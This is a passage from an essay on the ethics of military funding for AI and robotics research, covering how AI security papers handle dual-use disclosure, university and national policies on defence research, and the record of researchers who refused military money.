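| Recognition of dual use | 57% |
| Released code or attack prompts | 50% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| Withheld or limited code, with security as the stated reason | 7% |

Concrete countermeasures included telling a vendor about a new flaw, limiting access to the code, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Counting general advice, such as keeping systems well configured, raises the share to 33%. Nine papers (17%) described getting around an AI model's safety limits, and none of them mentioned reporting the method to the company that made the model.

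Of the papers that mentioned dual use, 52% offered at least general advice to defenders, compared with 9% of the others. The gap was smaller for concrete countermeasures (23% against 4%) and could be due to chance in so small a sample. Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to discuss dual use than those that did not (70% against 44%), so discussing the risk was not associated with withholding them.

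The study measures only what the papers state, so it would miss any warning a team might have given a company privately, and 43% of the papers did not mention whether the code was available. Most agents also automated known attacks, for which general advice is often right. Even so, researchers who isolated their own laboratories had evidently thought about what the agent could do, and most of them wrote nothing specific about protecting anyone else.

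Six leading security conferences can now reject papers that don't meet their ethics requirements. The strictest, USENIX Security, requires authors to weigh benefits against harms, explain why they went ahead, and list either their safeguards or the remaining risks. Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will be enough, because authors can meet most of them by writing a better ethics section. The two researchers would require advice to defenders and an explanation of how authors decided what to release.

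### Published failures

*When Failures Travel*, a 2026 paper, argues that failed models, abandoned datasets and documented limitations can help armed forces, because a military laboratory that reads about them can avoid dead ends and see which weakness to work on next. Authors would normally feel free to publish such results even when they withhold a dangerous tool. The paper calls its analysis preliminary. It traces flows of knowledge and does not test military systems, so it offers a plausible mechanism but does not measure how large the effect is.

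DoD's "one small problem" funding calls give it some support, since officials could hardly have written them without scientists' frank reports of failure.

Hiding failures would probably do more harm than publishing them. An unreliable tracker most endangers the people near its target, and reports that it confuses vehicles in smoke give lawyers and test engineers a reason to keep it out of a weapon. A military laboratory with its own sensors and test range would find many of the faults anyway, while journalists and humanitarian groups usually have only the published record.

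## Whether researchers and universities should take military money

Rules on secrecy and foreign partners bind only scientists who have taken DoD money. Scientists can refuse it, and a few do. The mathematician William Thurston, in *Military Funding in Mathematics* (1987), described turning down military money when he needed funds for computing at Princeton. More than one person criticised him on ethical grounds for refusing.

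Researchers rarely refuse military money. In The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War* (about 2003), the physicist Steven Weinberg said that many scientists had refused it during the Vietnam War but that he knew of nobody still doing so. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists attributed this to the lack of any other funder in many fields. The number of scientists who accept military money is therefore poor evidence that accepting it is right.

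### What a scientist can foresee

Many people defend basic research (6.1) by saying that nobody can foresee its uses, and that people are responsible only for consequences they could have foreseen. If both claims hold, a mathematician with a 6.1 grant is no more to blame for a missile than someone who writes a calculus textbook.

Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher and former naval officer, supports the factual half of this argument. In 2024 she told PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news outlet, that the work DoD funds at universities is often "far removed" from weapons and that much of it "never sees a conflict". Project Hindsight's finding that scientists seldom knew all the uses of their work also supports her view.

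Critics reply that a scientist can foresee a military use without foreseeing a particular weapon. The military analyst Peter Singer told Connecticut Public (2014) about a researcher with a Navy contract for a baseball-playing robot who insisted that the work had nothing to do with war. Singer doubted that the Navy was interested in baseball, and asked how catching a fly ball might resemble intercepting a missile. Some funders have been open about their military aims. Tony Tether, then DARPA's director, enjoyed working on "technologies whose exact military uses are not clear, but their usefulness is". According to Thurston, an Army Research Office official told mathematicians in 1986 that the mission of its mathematics programme was "shock, blast, and penetration".

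These two sides are using different tests. Holding scientists responsible only for weapons they could have described in advance would clear almost everyone with a 6.1 grant, while holding them responsible for any military use would clear almost nobody, including engineers working on artificial lungs for wounded soldiers. It is more sensible to ask what the funding call describes, since calls often steer even basic research towards military problems. Applicants to DARPA's Mind's Eye programme could picture a soldier using their camera at a checkpoint, whereas someone proving a theorem about networks could not picture a specific use like that.

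The armed forces can use published research even if the researchers refused military money. A scientist interviewed for Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* said that once a paper is public "the military can take whatever it wants". Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built a robot controlled by living rat neurons, refused military money because he did not want the armed forces to get credit for his accomplishments.

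Potter kept a note on his bulletin board, adapted from the philosopher John Passmore: a scientist who takes the Navy's money knowing the work will be useless to it is cheating, and one who knows it will be useful must take responsibility for the outcome. The physicist Peter Zimmerman seems to have been content for scientists to take money for work the military couldn't use. He opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile defence programme, but advised friends to take its money and "do some useful physics with it". Doing so would be cheating only if they misled officials about what they would do. Passmore's dilemma also leaves out the most common case, in which the scientist does not know whether the work will be useful.

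### Whether somebody else would do it

Another common argument for taking military money is that refusal changes nothing, because another group will take the grant. This assumes that an equally capable group wants it, that the group would get similar results at about the same time, and that people are responsible only for the difference their own choice makes.

The first two assumptions are sometimes true. Civil money would probably have produced fast object detectors anyway, but hardly anyone except an air force would have paid for software that wins dogfights. Replacements are also harder to find when experts are scarce, so a refusal could slow a project down. Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in 1986 that universities had hundreds of unfilled posts in the field, while DARPA expected the number of graduate students on its projects to double in each of the next two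 years.

Researchers who defend taking military money by arguing that someone else would do the same work also have to give up some of the credit, because the other group would have produced the same medical benefits and safety features. They can still claim to do good by taking the grant, but only if they are more careful, or more willing to object, than the person who would otherwise have had it.

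Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia reject the idea that people are responsible only for the difference they make. They borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who uses it for people who contribute to a harmful system, or benefit from it, without controlling it or doing the harm directly. They argue that military funding has shaped AI since the 1960s and that methods from the field are now essential parts of weapons. In their view, AI researchers are implicated in the harm because they supply those methods and receive grants, salaries and status in return, so they should use their position to resist the harm and support its victims.

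Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia say they do not mean to assign blame. They expect more of tenured professors than of junior researchers, and note that foreign students may face extra risks if they protest. They suggest civilian government grants, professional societies, foundations and crowdfunding as alternatives to military money.

The difficulty is that implication covers so many people, including computer scientists who have never had a military grant but whose methods end up in drones. It gives them a reason to do something, but not specifically to refuse grants. For researchers who cannot avoid military money, the two also suggest looking for ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective action. Accepting a grant while planning to defeat its purpose comes close to what Passmore called cheating.

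Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist now at the University of Michigan, accepts that the military pays for some virtuous research, but he refuses its money anyway. He told the student newspaper Trinity News that his refusal is "a testimony", which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". This reason does not depend on slowing down any weapon. Taking harmless grants would blur the message, so he also turns down work he considers good.

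### Legitimate defence and control over use

Supporters of military research can also defend its purpose openly. They can argue that countries have a right to protect themselves and need equipment that works, and that deterrence may prevent a war. If so, helping them is at least permissible and may be a duty. As an undergraduate, Douglas Osheroff, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, worked on Air Force-funded infrared observations of the centre of the Milky Way. The Air Force wanted a map of the bright background so that it could pick out incoming missiles. Osheroff called the work valuable for science and "good for the country and defense", and saw nothing wrong with it.

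Captain John Hobday of ONR gave examples that are even easier to defend. A detector for chemical and biological agents could protect passengers on the New York subway, and he asked how artificial blood could be "anything but defensive".

Kuipers and Potter are pacifists and reject the premise that war can be justified. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who call killing a human "a profound, unrepairable harm", seem close to this view. But someone who accepts wars of self-defence can also object to military funding, because scientists do not choose which wars their work is used in. A tank detector built for an army defending its country will also work for an army invading another. Potter's father worked on a radar that people at the time described as a way to map Venus. It did map Venus, and according to Potter the technology now steers cruise missiles. On this view, a scientist who takes military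 money is trusting later governments as well as the present one.

Civil funding would not give scientists control over published work either, but a military funder usually gets more than the paper. Thurston argued that the most important thing it buys is access to researchers' minds and workplaces, and that his way of thinking mattered more than his theorems. The funder may also become a customer. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes DoD as one of the biggest patrons of the university's robotics laboratory, paying for basic research and later buying the results. The laboratory's start-up directory lists 13 companies, including Ghost Robotics, which makes four-legged robots.

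Thurston also had an objection that holds even if every war is just. He argued that an army depends on authority and acts by coercion while a university depends on open argument, so a society is healthier if it keeps them apart. He thought true military research was secretive by nature and did not belong on a campus at all. Probasco, by contrast, told PublicSource that the world might be "much worse" if universities took no part, because a democracy needs people who disagree loudly and present their evidence in public. Both want open debate, but if the research moved to military laboratories, as Thurston's principle implies, the public would probably see less of it.

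Thurston also disagreed with colleagues who argued that scientists should go along with a strong military because voters had chosen it. He pointed out that mathematical societies were lobbying Congress and the Pentagon for military research money at the time, so they were helping to make the decision they claimed to obey.

### Changing the military, or changing the field

Peter Kerwin, a spokesperson for Carnegie Mellon University, told PublicSource that defence projects let the university take part in "important conversations about ethics and moral decision-making". The argument is that the armed forces will use AI in any case, and that experts who work with them can make it safer than outsiders could. There is some evidence for this. In 2019 Carnegie Mellon hosted a listening session of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, which went on to recommend the ethical principles that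 DoD adopted in 2020. DoD has since neglected much of the work of applying them, so the advisers influenced the wording of the principles more than their application.

Critics think military funders influence researchers more than researchers influence them. Kuipers described how this had happened to colleagues. A scientist begins with a project that is "completely fine". When the grant comes up for renewal, the programme officer asks for the same research with a military example in the proposal. At the next renewal, money for pure research is short, but there is some for an application the military needs. Later the scientist has to visit commanders and persuade them that the work will help in the field. Students depend on the grant at every stage, so each step is hard to refuse, and after a decade or two the scientist has become "a different person".

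After his doctorate, Benjamin Kuipers worked on cognitive maps, which are mental models of places, and found that the only agency interested in the work wanted smart cruise missiles. He switched to AI in medicine. In his essay *Why don't I take military funding?* (2004, revised since), he explained that he did not want his life's work to contribute to war.

Kuipers's account rests on people he knew, so it shows how the slippery slope works but not how common it is. Thompson tried to measure the effect on the whole field. He calculated that NSF paid for 69% of basic research in academic computer science in 1976 and about 31% in 1985, when DoD paid for considerably more. *Military direction of academic CS research*, an opinion piece in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, used a similar comparison to conclude that military agencies now directed most of the field's academic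 research.

The 69% and 31% would be the same whether DoD had changed what people studied or had paid for more of what they already wanted to do. Thompson's evidence about particular subjects is better. He wrote that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had left ordinary software research short of money, and that software experts were working on a military programming language and would soon move on to missile defence.

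Thompson and Thurston also worried that military funding discouraged criticism. Thompson thought that computer scientists were reluctant to criticise large military projects because their field depended on the money. Thurston quoted a senior defence official, Donald Hicks, who wanted to cut off scientists who take DoD money and then "bite the hand that feeds them" by speaking against its projects. Insiders who fear for their grants are unlikely to push hard for safer systems. Tenure helps by protecting a professor's job, but it does not protect the grant that pays the students.

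Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan acknowledged in *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think* (2019) that every funder tries to influence research, and they welcomed the way NSF's robotics programme had encouraged new collaborations. Influence is therefore an objection only if the funder's aims are bad or its share of the money is too large. They added that a grant lets the funder use the scientist's good name. According to Thurston, the head of the SDI office that funded university research said he wanted to tell Congress that "this fellow at MIT" was getting money for the programme, because that was "something to sell".

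Thurston rejected the claim that military grants divert money from bombs to better uses. The entire federal budget for mathematics was about one five-thousandth of the military budget, so military grants for mathematics made no difference to the supply of bombs. He thought the prestige the Pentagon gained from the grants was worth far more to it than the money.

### Civil benefits and the need for money

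Military research has produced things that civilians value, including the internet, satellite navigation and early work on messenger RNA. If the public benefits are large and the link to weapons is weak, accepting the money may do more good than harm.

Military funding should be compared with spending the same money through a civilian agency. Thurston believed that NSF funding produced far more mathematical ideas per dollar than military funding, though he gave only his impression of the breadth of the research. The history of the internet gives some support to both sides. DARPA paid for the network and its main protocols, but a computer science department without a defence contract could not join. In 1986 Thompson predicted that military priorities would badly harm civilian networking. He was too pessimistic, because NSF paid for networks that connected the other universities and built a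 national one on DARPA's protocols. Inventing the network required a funder willing to take a long-term risk, but the public benefit depended on a civilian agency having its own money to extend it.

Many scientists accept military grants because civilian money is not always available. Ken Hoffman, who represented the American mathematical societies in Washington, compared their position to Dunkirk, where the boats might leak but anyone who waited on the beach for a troop carrier would be left behind. Thurston replied that mathematicians were not under attack and could make an honest case for civilian funding.

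Hoffman's point is still persuasive for a young scientist, who may not get a second chance. It is weaker for a professional society, which can lobby for other money, so Thurston left individual grants to each person's conscience but asked the American Mathematical Society to stop promoting military funding. He also noticed that grants affect colleagues who have refused them. If a department shares out its military money, students have to accept some of it to stay, and if it does not, the students of professors who refuse are likely to be worse off.

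### Carnegie Mellon and the unarmed vehicle

Most American universities let individual professors decide whether to take military money, but make rules about secrecy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988), for example, bars academic departments from "restricted" research, which means classified work and any project that requires delaying publication by more than six months. Separate units, such as the Software Engineering Institute, may do such work, but students cannot use it for academic credit while it stays restricted. The university also may not make work on restricted projects a condition of admission or financial aid.

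In unclear cases, the university weighs the new knowledge a project could produce against damage to the open atmosphere of the campus. This test leaves out harm to people outside the university, so an academic department could accept a grant to improve missile guidance if it could publish the results. PublicSource's *Whose drone is this?* reports that two students met the vice provost for research in 2018 and came away understanding that his office checked where classified research took place, not whether it was moral.

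The university says it does no weapons research, but whether that is true depends on what counts as a weapon. Widder and colleagues describe a debate in its School of Computer Science in which one interpretation of "non-weapons" research included Crusher, a self-driving tactical vehicle, because the university had not built any weapons onto it. That interpretation is not part of the 1988 policy.

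Crusher was a six-wheeled vehicle that DARPA and the Army paid for and unveiled in 2006. Its developers expected vehicles like it to work in convoys or support roles at first and in tactical roles later, according to Carnegie Mellon Today. *Crushing advance for troops*, in The Engineer, reports that the planned field experiments included "representative sensing and weapons payloads". The vehicle left the university unarmed, but calling the work "non-weapons" was misleading about the vehicle's purpose, because its funders already intended to test it with weapons or stand-ins for them.

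Carnegie Mellon's DoD awards have included roughly $5.4 million for automated trauma care on the battlefield, $8.6 million for portable artificial lungs, and more than $13 million for threat recognition tools meant to increase a soldier's "lethality and survivability". A single label can be fair for some of these projects, but applying it to all of them hides the differences that matter most to people deciding whether to join one.

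A rule about purpose addresses the right question but would exclude few projects. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* policy forbids programmes whose "sole or primary purpose" is the destruction of human life, and an object tracker or a self-driving vehicle nearly always has another purpose. In *Conflicted Intelligence* (2020), the Dutch peace organisation PAX does not consider military collaboration "necessarily problematic in itself", and mentions automated landing and refuelling as less controversial uses. It wants universities to know how others could use their technology before they agree to develop it.

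*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2024) takes a similar middle position. Many universities require ethics training and administrative oversight for industry money, and the paper recommends at least the same scrutiny for military money, but not that universities give it up. *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) recommends disclosing indirect military links in publications and helping colleagues move away from defence funding, even for work that is not explicitly military.

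Illah Nourbakhsh, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist, forbids military funding in his laboratory but does not want the university to regulate it. He told PublicSource that other kinds of research can do harm too, and he prefers to teach students to judge for themselves. He recognises that many colleagues cannot afford to do the same.

### Germany, Japan and the European Union

Many German universities have adopted a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause, which commits them to research for peaceful or civil purposes. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986. The clauses vary in wording, and many are short declarations that leave the university to decide difficult cases. PublicSource noted in 2018 that German universities had also done research for the Pentagon.

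German states disagree about civil clauses, which limit university research to civil uses. Bremen's law requires its universities to have one, while North Rhine-Westphalia dropped a similar requirement in 2019. Bavaria banned them in July 2024, and its law lets the state oblige universities to cooperate with the armed forces when national security requires it. Opponents challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025. Both sides appeal to academic freedom, because a civil clause can stop a professor from accepting a defence contract and the Bavarian law can stop a university from deciding collectively to refuse one.

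The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scholars, declared in 1950 and 1967 that scientists should not do research for war. It reaffirmed those statements on 24 March 2017, two years after the defence ministry's procurement agency began offering grants to universities. The council objected that government officials would intervene too much in the funded research. It asked universities to review proposals that might have military uses on technical and ethical grounds, but did not forbid anyone to apply.

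In 2022 the council told the government that it was hard to separate dual-use research, in the trade-law sense, from other research. Some people took this as a reversal of the 2017 statement, but that statement stayed in place. Under a law passed in June 2025, the council was due to become a separate corporation in October 2026. Critics feared the law would weaken the council's independence from the government.

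The European Union's rule applies to the funding rather than to the university. The regulation for Horizon Europe, its main research programme from 2021 to 2027, requires an "exclusive focus on civil applications", while the European Defence Fund pays for military projects. Eligibility for Horizon money depends on the project's aim, so a team may use it to develop a drone that inspects power lines even if soldiers could use the same navigation software. Much research that counts as dual use under trade law is therefore eligible.

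The European Commission wants to loosen the rule. In April 2025 it proposed letting the programme's fund for start-ups invest in companies with defence products, and the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a version of this later that year. In July 2025 the Commission also proposed opening the next programme, for 2028 to 2034, to dual-use research. Supporters hope to avoid paying twice for similar technology. The present rule helps scientists who object to military work, because they can apply to Horizon without checking whether each call has a military aim.

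Applied to a publishable object-tracking project and to an unarmed military vehicle like Crusher, the rules would give different answers.

| Rule | What it tests | Publishable tracker with a civil aim | Unarmed military vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, 1988 | Limits on publication | Allowed | Allowed, though restricted work must stay in separate units |
| University of Louisville | Whether killing is the sole or primary purpose | Allowed | Probably allowed |
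| German civil clause | Civil or peaceful purpose | Usually allowed | Probably refused |
| Japan's 2017 statement | No fixed test, but asks for a review | Review if a military use seems possible | Review |
| Horizon Europe, main rule | Focus on civil applications | Eligible | Not eligible |

### What refusal has achieved

Collective refusal has sometimes changed an institution's plans. In 2018 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) over a new centre for military AI. KAIST then said it would no longer do research on autonomous weapons, according to NEXTpittsburgh, which described the 50 boycotters as affiliated with the school. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an open letter from researchers in 30 countries, which suggests the pressure came from outside. KAIST's president said it had never intended to build such weapons, so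 it is unclear how much research the boycott stopped.

The protest by Google's staff changed Project Maven's supplier but did not stop the project. It therefore succeeded only for those whose aim was to avoid working on Maven rather than to stop it.

Universities have also won concessions by refusing the conditions attached to military money rather than the money itself. In 1981 DARPA asked academic chip designers to keep foreign citizens away from their equipment. Caltech agreed, but faculty at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused. Later the presidents of 12 technical societies wrote to the defence secretary about limits on scientific conferences and received some reassurances. Thompson credited such collective action with holding DoD "at bay". Asking for better terms is easier than giving up a grant, and DoD had an interest in keeping good researchers.

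Japan offers the clearest sign of an effect on a whole funding programme. University applications to the defence ministry's scheme fell from 58 in 2015 to 23 in 2016, before the council's statement, and to 12 in 2018. They rose again in the 2020s. The early fall suggests that the public argument leading up to the statement discouraged applicants. Companies and public institutes could still apply, so the fall in university applications does not show that the research stopped.

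Refusal can be hard to sustain. Some nuclear physicists left weapons work after the Second World War, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, later said that almost all of them had returned to government research because it was "just too exciting". Groves was not a neutral witness. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers, found that fewer than 1% of those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons said they would do nothing if their own organisation took it on. But the actions they could choose included signing a petition, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary or a grant.

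Individual refusals are harder to assess. Kuipers and Nourbakhsh both had successful careers without military money, but scientists who refused it and then left research are much less likely to appear in newspaper articles. Nobody seems to have compared the careers of people who refused with those of similar colleagues who accepted, so both Hoffman's warning about being left on the beach and the hope that scientists can refuse without much harm to their careers remain plausible but untested.
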